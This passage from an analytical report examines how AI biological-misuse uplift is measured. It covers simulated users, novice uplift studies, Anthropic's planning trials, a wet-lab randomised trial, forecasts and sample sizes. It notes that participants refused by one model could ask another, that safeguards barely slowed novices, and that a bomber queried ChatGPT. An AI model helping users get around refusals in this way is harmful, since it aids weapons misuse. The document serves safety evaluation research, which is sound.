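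This correction deals only with false alarms. If a judge misses harmful results, the reported rate is too low, and people would have to examine replies it had marked as safe to detect the error. The people in this study also labelled whether the model had tried to comply, so a program that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. An outcome-based evaluation needs a stricter check of whether the components work, separately and together. For a safe stand-in task, the evaluator could sometimes check this by running the product.

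### A simulated user is not a person

Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model without safeguards can serve as a cheap but imperfect substitute for a non-expert. How good a substitute it is depends on how the weak model uses the help it gets. Zhang notes that automated tests are reproducible and cover many topics, but poorly represent how people go back and forth with a model and revise their approach.

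Evidence from harmless tasks shows that simulated users can overstate or understate how well an AI system performs with real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers of the same AI customer-service agent. The simulated customers were too cooperative, giving complete information early and rarely objecting to mistakes, and the agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

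In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 31% of real American customers. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded with only 39% of the real ones. Some of the difference between simulated and real customers could be chance, because the paper sorted the tasks by just five simulated runs each.

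The gap can be much larger when people have to judge the model's advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did worse than people who used a search engine or any other method they liked. Many users left out important details or didn't adopt a correct suggestion. Simulated users did better than the human participants, and their results only weakly predicted the participants' results. The models date from 2024, so current ones might do better.

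If the simulated user in a misuse test is more able than the people in the threat model, the combined score will be too high, and an evaluator will expect novices to succeed where they would get stuck. A less able simulated user will make the score too low, even when the replies contain everything a person would need. The evaluator can check for this second error by having a more capable model combine the saved replies. If the score rises by much more than that model's own knowledge explains, the simulated user was holding the score down. To find out whether the score is too high or too low for a particular group of people, the evaluator needs some of them to attempt a safe version of the same task.

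## Trials with people on planning and computer tasks

The medical trial by Bean and colleagues showed that a model's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to how well people do with it. Users leave out details, misread replies, or give up. They also check one source against another, which can help them catch a mistake or lead them to abandon a correct answer.

A simple formula shows how these habits affect the result. Let m be the probability that the model gives the user a correct answer, k the probability that the user keeps a correct answer, and r the probability that the user replaces a wrong answer with the right one. Then

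user's success rate = m × k + (1 − m) × r

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a novice keeps 70% of its correct answers and repairs 10% of its wrong ones. The novice succeeds 46% of the time. An expert who keeps 95% and repairs 40% succeeds 73% of the time, more often than the model alone. If a new model is right 80% of the time, the novice's success rate rises to 58%. But if the new model's explanations are harder to follow and the novice keeps only 55% of its correct answers, the rate stays at 46%.

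Giving the model an exam measures only m, and only for questions the evaluator has worded well. To measure k and r, evaluators need human participants.

### Novices with several models

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people who said they had little or no experience with complex biological experiments. The study came from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The researchers used two study designs and eight sets of tasks, all done on a computer ("in silico").

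| | No technical background | Technical background |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 47 |
| Tasks | Six sets of biology questions | Two sets of long coding and design tasks |
| Time limit per task | 1.5 to 6 hours | 5 to 13 hours |
| Comparison | Each person alternated between working with and without models | Each person worked in one randomly assigned condition, usually on one task |

When participants alternate between tasks with and without a model, one unusually able person can't skew the comparison, because that person contributes to both conditions. However, people may remember what a model taught them when they move on to a task without one, which would make the measured uplift too small.

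All participants could search the internet. The assisted group could also use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini gave different answers about a laboratory step and did outside research to settle the question. A trial with a single model would not have shown participants using models together in this way.

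After statistical adjustment, access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. For a group that starts at 5%, that interval corresponds to an accuracy with model access of between about 12% and 27%.

Both percentages are low partly because three of the question sets required people to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Someone guessing would get a question with four statements right one time in 16, and a question with more statements much less often. The assisted group also made fewer wrong selections per question, so the improvement doesn't depend on all-or-nothing marking.

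| Test | Novices with models | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 27.7% | Novices without models 5.1%, experts 22.2% |
| Practical work with human pathogens | 41.3% | Novices without models 10.4%, experts 31.0%, average model alone 41.1% |
| Molecular biology techniques | 25.3% | Experts 32.5%, models alone 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench, on practical biology research | 42.2% | Models alone 60.5% |
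| Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test | 27.8% | Average model alone 10.7%, best model alone 21.1% |

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had at least 90, so some of the novices' lead may come from the extra time.

On most tests, the best model working alone did better than the novices who had access to it. In terms of the formula, the novices lost more correct answers than they repaired wrong ones. In their notes, 83% of assisted participants mentioned checking what a model had told them, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing models. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but this is a correlation from exam questions, and deferring would work less well on tasks where the models are usually wrong.

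Humanity's Last Exam provides only weak evidence that novices can improve on a model's answers. People with models beat even the best model alone on this test, an apparent exception, but it used only 18 questions, with one person on each. A few participants also found questions from the test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

The models seem to have helped partly by correcting mistakes. Zhang and colleagues estimate that access to them added 37 percentage points to the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error, although the interval runs from 6 to 67. Participants named explanations of concepts as the most useful form of assistance in 35% of their ratings, and error detection in only 12%.

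Participants were overconfident even with a model's help. When they were completely certain of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without models. Acting on those answers would often lead to mistakes they didn't expect.

### Did the safeguards get in the way?

A language model read participants' written comments for signs of difficulty with safeguards and found none in 89.6% of cases. The study's summary describes this as 89.6% of participants with models reporting little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite safeguards. The measure is weaker than that description suggests, because it would count someone who met a refusal and didn't write about it.

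The percentages for assisted participants also all match counts out of 77, although only 57 people took part. People who worked on several tests were probably counted more than once. The labels may also be unreliable, because the same automated reader applied "LLM refusal" to 22% of the unassisted cases, where people had no model to use.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that the safeguards did not prevent a large improvement on these questions. Having several models probably helped participants, because someone refused by one model could ask another. Two of the four models that the researchers ran alone on the longest task refused most or all of it.

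### When everyone already has the key paper

The longest task was a design exercise of up to 13 hours. People with models scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The exercise was the only one of the eight task sets on which models didn't help.

The researchers had given both groups the published paper describing the method the task relied on and up to two hours to study it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the models' advantage, because participants no longer had to find the paper, only interpret it. One participant without a model wrote that having one seemed less necessary here than on tasks that involved finding and summarising information. The models that worked alone did not receive the paper but consistently found suitable literature, so they could have helped participants with the search if it had been part of the task.

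An invented example shows how strongly this can affect a trial.

| | Internet only | Internet and model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find their own sources | 20% | 55% | 35 points |
| Everyone receives the key paper | 55% | 55% | 0 points |

The model and the assisted group's success rate are the same in both rows. The uplift disappears because outside information has raised the baseline. The relevant figure depends on the threat model. Somebody who studied the subject may already have the paper, while a beginner may not know that it exists. An evaluator who hands out the paper assumes that finding it is not a bottleneck.

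This explanation for the real result is still a hypothesis, because no group tried the task without the paper. Only about 15 people did the task, and their instructions accidentally left out a required section, although this affected both groups. A trial with all four groups in the table above would test the explanation directly.

### Limits of the study

Ten people gave all the answers on six of the eight task sets. They covered about 200 questions, usually with two people per question. Another ten people might have produced quite different results. Some participants had worked on testing language models, which could make them better at using models than most beginners. The researchers relied on participants' own descriptions of their backgrounds, and one participant's notes mention past laboratory work.

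Participants knew whether they had access to a model, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. Those without access may have expected to fail and stopped sooner, since the rules let participants finish once they thought they were no longer making progress.

The study's platform recorded the use of its own models, but the researchers couldn't rule out that participants cheated by using other models elsewhere. Most of those answering written questions were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for success, so they had little reason to cheat. Any cheating would have made the measured uplift too small.

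The study also tested answers and computer work, not whether anyone could carry out an experiment. Many questions listed the correct options, which real users wouldn't have.

### Planning trials by AI developers

In a planning trial, participants spend hours or days writing a plan, which experts then mark. In 2024, RAND compared biological attack plans written by people who had only the internet with plans written by people who also had a language model, and found no significant difference. OpenAI ran a related study the same year on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither increase was statistically significant.

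A year later, Anthropic found a clear difference. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, each group had 8 to 10 people, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. The institute listed no such trial by the other six developers it compared.

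People with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the internet-only group, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training develop such weapons, and released it with stricter safeguards as a precaution. The company presents the trial as an update to earlier research that found no effect, because models had since improved. Safeguards may also explain part of the contrast with RAND's study, whose participants used public models that sometimes refused their requests.

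In a 2026 Anthropic trial, biologists with doctorates had to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult procedure already in the scientific literature. Markers scored each protocol on a 96-point scheme and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic published the results in April alongside Claude Mythos Preview.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
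|---|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | n/a | 4.0 |

People with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a comparison group of six who had only the internet. Still, nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best protocol contained two critical failures. The model working alone did about as well as biologists using it, so the biologists seem to have added little on average on this task, though five runs are too few to say more.

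These trials are also too small to rank successive models. The group using Opus 4.6 did worse than the group using the older Opus 4.5, but it had one day less, and groups of ten can easily differ by chance.

Three further exercises asked for more original work:

- For Opus 4.6, Anthropic divided 20 molecular biologists into a group with the model and a group with only the internet, and gave them up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the markers did not broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed.
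- For Mythos Preview, ten biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic reports that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Although Anthropic calls this an uplift trial, it describes no comparison group, so the amount of help is the markers' estimate.
- For Claude Mythos 5, five teams of three attempted a similar exercise. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but Anthropic found critical gaps in every plan. People's sense of being helped is therefore a poor substitute for marking their work.

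Anthropic concluded that none of these models could replace the world-leading specialists needed for new kinds of weapons. It was less confident about known weapons, and kept its stricter safeguards.

A harmless exercise in protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease came closest to challenging that conclusion. Anthropic paired six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with people skilled at using language models, which reduces the problem of poor prompting. With Mythos 5, two of the three non-specialist teams outscored every specialist team. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists were slightly ahead, but the markers couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The results suggest that the models narrowed the gap between specialists and other biologists, but don't measure uplift over the internet alone because every team used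 AI in both exercises.

### What a graded plan can show

A plan can get a high total score and still contain an error that ruins it. For example, a six-flight itinerary might have perfect hotels, visas and connections, except that the fourth flight leaves an hour before the third one lands. A marker who awarded points for each item might give it 95%, even though it would leave the traveller stranded.

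Anthropic counts critical failures separately for this reason, and the two measures can show different amounts of progress. Protocols written with Opus 4 earned 50% of the points, and those written with Opus 4.6 earned 52%. Anthropic reports a larger change in average critical failures, which fell from 8.4 to 6.6, though the two groups also had different amounts of time.

An average of a few failures can still mean that almost every protocol would fail. If each of the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent of the rest, the chance of a protocol having none of them would be

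(1 − average failures ÷ 18)¹⁸

| Average critical failures | Chance of having none |
|---|---|
| 6.6 | 0.03% |
| 4.5 | 0.6% |
| 4.3 | 0.7% |
| 1.8 | 15% |

Anthropic originally said that an average below 4.5 would be an important sign of growing capability. With Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, saying the new figure better represented the obstacles to turning a protocol into laboratory work. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, but Mythos Preview, which averaged 4.3 two months later, met only the old threshold.

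The calculation supports the stricter standard, since an average of 4.5 critical failures would leave fewer than one protocol in a hundred without any. Even so, a developer that moves a threshold shortly before a model reaches it weakens the threshold as an advance commitment. An average is also an awkward measure of misuse, because one flawless protocol among twelve could matter more than eleven bad ones. Anthropic partly addressed this by reporting the best result alongside the average.

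A critical failure in a written plan might not stop a determined person. Participants hand in their plan once, but someone carrying it out could notice that a step had failed, ask another model and try again. Their chance of finding the error depends on what they know. In its tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. A trial that allowed several rounds of correction would show how many of the failures people could fix before starting any physical work.

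A plan without critical failures would not guarantee success either. Anthropic stresses that, even for experts, a large gap would remain between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out. Part of that gap is practical skill, which written trials don't test. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined conversations from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that models can also give bad advice once the work begins.

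## Trials in a real laboratory

Participants in a written trial only submit a plan. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a randomised trial in which novices also did the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes its design and results. The trial is the largest public one of its kind and the public test that comes closest to measuring an outcome in biological misuse, although every task was a safe stand-in.

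The team recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. From June to August, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours). The team randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial is better evidence of their underlying capability than of the risk they pose when deployed.

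Participants had five tasks: a pipetting warm-up, three core tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and a production task) and a measurement task. The core tasks represented the laboratory work of making a virus. They used low-risk materials, and none used the product of another, so completing them all could not produce anything dangerous. Participants received a goal and a pass mark for each task but no instructions. They had to choose the materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked.

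The team took several precautions to keep the comparison fair:

- Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the draw.
- Participants worked on laptops that blocked AI sites for the internet group, including the AI answers in search engines. Only four of the 76 people in that group reported any use of AI for the tasks.
- Both groups could read discussion forums but not post on them, and they had no email or messaging.
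- Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed them together, so the scientists who assessed them didn't know which group each came from.

After the trial, the team lowered the pass mark for the production task to a fifth of its original level because participants had received too little material to reach it. Changing a threshold after a trial can bias the result, but the team made this change before learning who had been in which group.

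The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because staff supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous procedure. It was harder in other ways, since a real offender could study at home, ask people for help and continue after eight weeks.

### What happened

The main endpoint was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models did so, and five without them.

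| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting warm-up | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% |
| Production | 12% | 18% |
| Measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main result has a P-value of 0.759 on a one-sided test, which checks only whether the models helped. If the models made no difference, a trial like this would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time.

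The largest difference was in cell culture, where the P-value of 0.059 narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold. A two-sided test would have given about 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, which meets the threshold (P = 0.025). But the team tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so one result at this level is only suggestive. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and typically after three attempts instead of four.

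Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and personal ability. They estimate that access to the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how low the completion rates were, so it is weaker evidence than one they had committed to in advance.

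The team also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. More people reached each step with models than without, except for the last step of DNA assembly. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because nobody can reach step four of a task without passing the first three. Suppose 64 people in one group and 48 in the other start a task, and half of each group drops out at every later step. The first group leads by 64 to 48, then 32 to 24, then 16 to 12, even though it got no help after the start. Helping people start is still a benefit. Hong and colleagues used a statistical model that follows how far each person got, and estimated the probability that AI improved progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

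Success at the core tasks was concentrated in a few people. Five people in the internet group completed all three tasks. Fewer than two would have done so if ability at one task were unrelated to ability at the others, even allowing for the rule that people had to pass cell culture before starting production. Participants who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, but those who used the models more were not clearly more successful. A trial of this size includes too few of these able people to study them separately.

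### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the group consisted of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The table gives median forecasts for completing all three core tasks, along with the rates the trial team had assumed when choosing its sample size.

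| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters expected novices to do better than they did and models to help more. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for beginners. But their two medians imply that models would raise the success rate by a factor of 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4, while the superforecasters' medians imply a factor of 2. There were only 17 virologists, so the closeness of their estimate could be luck.

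Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the result of such a trial would change their estimates of the risk of real harm. The median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. When the same people imagined a repeat trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate rose to 0.7%. They therefore judged that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would slightly more than double the risk. The trial is a surrogate endpoint, and these forecasts are opinions about how well it tracks the harm, with no data on real attacks to check them against.

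After learning the results, forecasters expected 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Nine people completed the core tasks. If two more people with models had succeeded, their group would have been ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%, so the result is weak evidence about which group did better.

The 95% interval for the difference, which is more informative than the P-value, runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the group with models. The 15-point benefit implied by the median forecasts lies well outside this interval, as does the 21.6-point benefit that the team designed the trial to detect. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in eight weeks. It can't rule out a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%,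 because a 6.6-point gain is just inside the interval.

Hong and colleagues calculate that, because the baseline was so low, the trial had about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if the models had doubled the odds of success, and about a 75% chance if they had tripled them.

### How many people a trial needs

A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each group:

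n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The number 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%:

1. The first term is 2.80², or about 7.85.
2. The term in square brackets is 0.062 + 0.115, or about 0.176.
3. The difference between the rates is 0.066, and its square is about 0.0044.
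4. The result is 7.85 × 0.176 ÷ 0.0044, or about 320 people per group.

The trial had 76 participants in one group and 77 in the other. A one-sided test, like the one the team used, would need about 250 per group, more than three times as many. The required number changes sharply with the size of the effect.

| Increase from 6.6% | Success rate with the model | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 19.8% | 100 |
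| Twofold | 13.2% | 320 |
| One and a half times | 9.9% | 1,090 |

The trial's planned size was reasonable for the success rates the team expected, but their baseline estimate, which came from expert advice and pilot tests, was wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots, or longer trials so that more people have time to finish.

Researchers could also choose an endpoint that more people reach, but cell culture would not have solved the problem because detecting a rise from 55.3% to 68.8% takes about 200 people per group. Cell culture alone is also further from the harm than the full set of core tasks.

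Larger trials would be expensive, though perhaps less than they sound. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading sets of biology questions. Most of the trial's cost is fixed. Staff were scarcer than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. It is also hard to finish a trial before newer models come out, and companies launched four while this one was running.

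### What the notebooks revealed

Many readers took the result as evidence that novices failed because they lacked practical skill. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND tested this explanation by reviewing participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

The trials focused on DNA assembly. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right parts from a set and the right way to join them. A language model ought to be most useful for these choices, because they require no manual skill and can be made entirely at a computer.

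Of the 77 people with access to models, 60 requested materials for the task. The original analysis coded 56 of them as having requested the correct materials, and 12 succeeded. On those figures, almost everyone who requested materials got the planning right, but about four in five then failed at the lab work.

But the coding rule counted a request as correct if it included the right parts, even if it also included others. Many people had requested several parts because they didn't know which they needed. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded everyone by what they had used in their last attempt.

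| People with models who | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right parts | 56 | 33 |
| Also used the right method | not recorded | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the hands-on step | 21% | up to 41% |

In the original figures, 44 of the 48 people who requested materials and failed did so at the hands-on step. After recoding from the notebooks, only 17 are counted there. The other 31 had started the lab work with a wrong plan and could not have succeeded however well they carried it out.

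The 41% is an upper estimate because it assumes that people who chose wrongly would have done as well at the bench as people who chose correctly. Those who chose wrongly may also have been less careful workers. If all of them would have failed anyway, the hands-on success rate would be 20% (12 out of 60).

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice in the conversations, which explains some of the wrong choices. This agrees with an observation in the original paper. People with models had made their first request for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the correct ones, so the models seem to have sped up the decision without improving it.

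The notebook counts cover only the group with models, so they don't measure uplift. To find out whether the models led people into more mistakes than a search engine would have, researchers would need to recode the internet group in the same way.

A trial that records only passes and failures can estimate uplift but can't explain it. Even a record of each step can mislead if it shows what people asked for instead of what they used. If researchers save each decision, the advice that preceded it and the result, they can later distinguish bad advice from good advice carried out badly. This takes a lot of work, and the co-author writing for METR lists finding wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversation as one of the unsolved practical problems.

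### Do newer models change the result?

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared advice from mid-2025 and 2026 models. They found that the newer models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and answer badly written questions much better. Novices write many such questions, so the second improvement could matter as much as the first. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could show more uplift.

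If all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, a rough calculation gives about 25 people completing the assembly task instead of 12. That would have raised the group's success rate from 16% to 32%. The internet group's rate was 18%.

That is a projection, because nobody in the comparison of old and new models did any laboratory work. Participants would still have to complete the other core tasks, and the production task had a success rate of only 18% even with models. Better advice removes one known cause of failure, but only a trial can show how many people would still fail for other reasons.

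Other recent tests have the same limitation. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks on interpreting raw laboratory data, including the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that published papers tend to leave out.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran a much smaller trial, published in December 2025 as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure using harmless materials. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Each person could try twice.

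| | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every stage on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed every stage within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The group with o1 did better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if o1 made no difference, a first-attempt lead at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time. Experts also gave brief guidance to participants who were stuck, which probably raised success in both groups and made the comparison less clear. The researchers present the study as a pilot and don't claim to have established an effect.

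Seven people passed every daily check, but the analysis found no product for two of them, one in each group. The checks mainly recorded whether the experiment looked healthy, so a trial that ended with them would have overstated success in both groups.

The pilot is most useful for what the researchers observed as people worked. In an early version, volunteers used a model with voice and video, which the team had expected to suit beginners better than text, but people found it distracting. Its instructions also included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have. The text model used in the final version seemed to avoid this problem, but its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed people down.

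The Los Alamos team concluded that formal significance tests make little sense for such trials because people vary too much and success is hard to measure. They prefer detailed records of how people use the model at each stage. The SecureBio and RAND findings support keeping such records, since the notebooks explained failures that the success rates had obscured. But records alone don't measure how much a model raises the chance of success, and developers need some estimate of that to decide on safeguards. A trial with ten people can show that a model invents buttons, but it is too small to measure how often this stops someone from finishing.

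The team also recommends choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because their own control group did too well to leave much room for improvement. The trial by Hong and colleagues had the opposite problem, a control group with a very low success rate. Such a low baseline works well if the model helps a great deal, but a trial needs hundreds of people to detect a mere doubling of a small success rate.

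### Is practical skill the barrier?

The results have two main explanations. Either laboratory work depends on practical skill that text can't teach, or the models of mid-2025 were not yet good enough. Forecasts depend on which is right, because better models could quickly remove the second barrier but perhaps not the first.

The relevant skill is *tacit knowledge*, meaning know-how that is hard to write down. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) describes it as including the many small decisions at the bench that never appear in a paper's methods section. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, and emphasises the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate procedures require.

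Several findings fit this explanation. In the computer tasks that Zhang and colleagues studied, novices with models had about four times the odds of a correct answer, but the laboratory trial found no clear gain at its main endpoint. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Between weeks two and eight, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

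Experienced researchers report something similar. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. These researchers already have the practical skill that novices lack, so missing skill can't fully explain why AI helps them less there. Some laboratory tasks may take time and manual work, however skilled the person doing them.

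However, the pattern across tasks does not fit the skill explanation well. Cell culture requires sterile technique and the ability to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, and experts had expected it to be hard to learn without a teacher. More than half of the internet group managed it with neither a teacher nor AI, and it was the core task in which models showed the clearest sign of helping. The models gave no apparent benefit in DNA assembly, where many people failed at a choice they could have made at a desk. If practical skill were the main barrier, we would expect more people to fail at cell culture and the models to help more with DNA assembly.

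Tacit knowledge may also not stay tacit. Revill and Jefferson argued before the trial that information and communications technology had already partly eroded it. Once somebody films a technique, a beginner can learn at least some of it without a mentor. The participants' preference for YouTube may therefore mean that text was not enough, but also that a free website supplied some of what was missing.

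How people used the models also complicates the results. Some barely used them over eight weeks, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. A beginner may not know what to photograph or what to ask. A lack of skill with AI would look the same in the success rates as a lack of skill at the bench, but practice or a better model could overcome the lack of AI skill much sooner.

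Current models have trouble deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test separate from the older LAB-Bench, gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a decision and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge to choose better. An expert could supply such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't. Following an established procedure should be easier, though, than making these open research decisions.

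On the present evidence, weak advice contributed substantially to failure in at least one task, and lack of practical skill was also a barrier. Of the 29 people who took the right parts and method to the bench, 17 still failed. Some of the 17 may have received bad advice at a later step, so this failure rate doesn't measure practical skill alone.

### A trial that could separate the explanations

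METR's pilot, which randomly assigned people an older or a newer model for the same task, is a possible starting point. A laboratory version could use a safe stand-in task and add a group that receives a written plan experts have checked is correct. Comparing the older and newer models would show whether better models help novices more, and the group with the plan would show how well novices can do with good advice. The two explanations predict different results, as in this invented example.

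| Group | If practical skill is the barrier | If weak advice was the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 15% | 15% |
| Internet and a mid-2025 model | 15% | 15% |
| Internet and a current model | 17% | 35% |
| Internet and a checked plan | 20% | 40% |

If people with the checked plan did well but people with the current model did not, either the model still gives poor advice or novices fail to get good advice out of it. The saved conversations could show which. People with the model might even do better than people with the plan, because the model, unlike a written plan, can answer questions and help them recover from mistakes.

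Detecting a rise from 15% to 35% takes about 70 people per group, or 280 in all, less than twice the size of the 2025 trial. The co-author writing for METR notes that adding another model is straightforward once a team has recruited participants. The older model might be harder to get, since developers withdraw old versions.

The Los Alamos team's proposal to divide a procedure into independent segments would also help. Researchers would record when participants chose the wrong parts and then give them the right ones, so that everyone attempted the hands-on step. In the 2025 trial, this would have replaced the estimate of "up to 41%" with a measured rate for all 60 people. Researchers would still need to record how many people finished without a correction, because nobody would give a real offender the right parts.

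## Watching for accumulated harm after release

In a trial, researchers give people a task and count how many finish it. After release, people choose their own tasks, and the developer has a record of what they asked. That record includes requests from real offenders with real motives, which no trial can supply, but it has no comparison group.

### Four real cases

On 1 January 2025, a US soldier shot himself just before blowing up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in a blast that caused minor injuries to seven people. He had asked ChatGPT separate factual questions about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and the legality of fireworks, according to the Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). Brown and colleagues use the case to show how questions can look harmless individually. The example is less clear than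 they suggest, because the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, records that he also asked directly about explosives and how to set them off.

The man was a Green Beret who had deployed twice to Afghanistan, so he may have known much of this already. A search engine could probably have answered his legal questions. Experts who spoke to the Las Vegas Review-Journal disagreed about ChatGPT's role. The published questions show what he wanted to know, but not whether the answers changed what he did.

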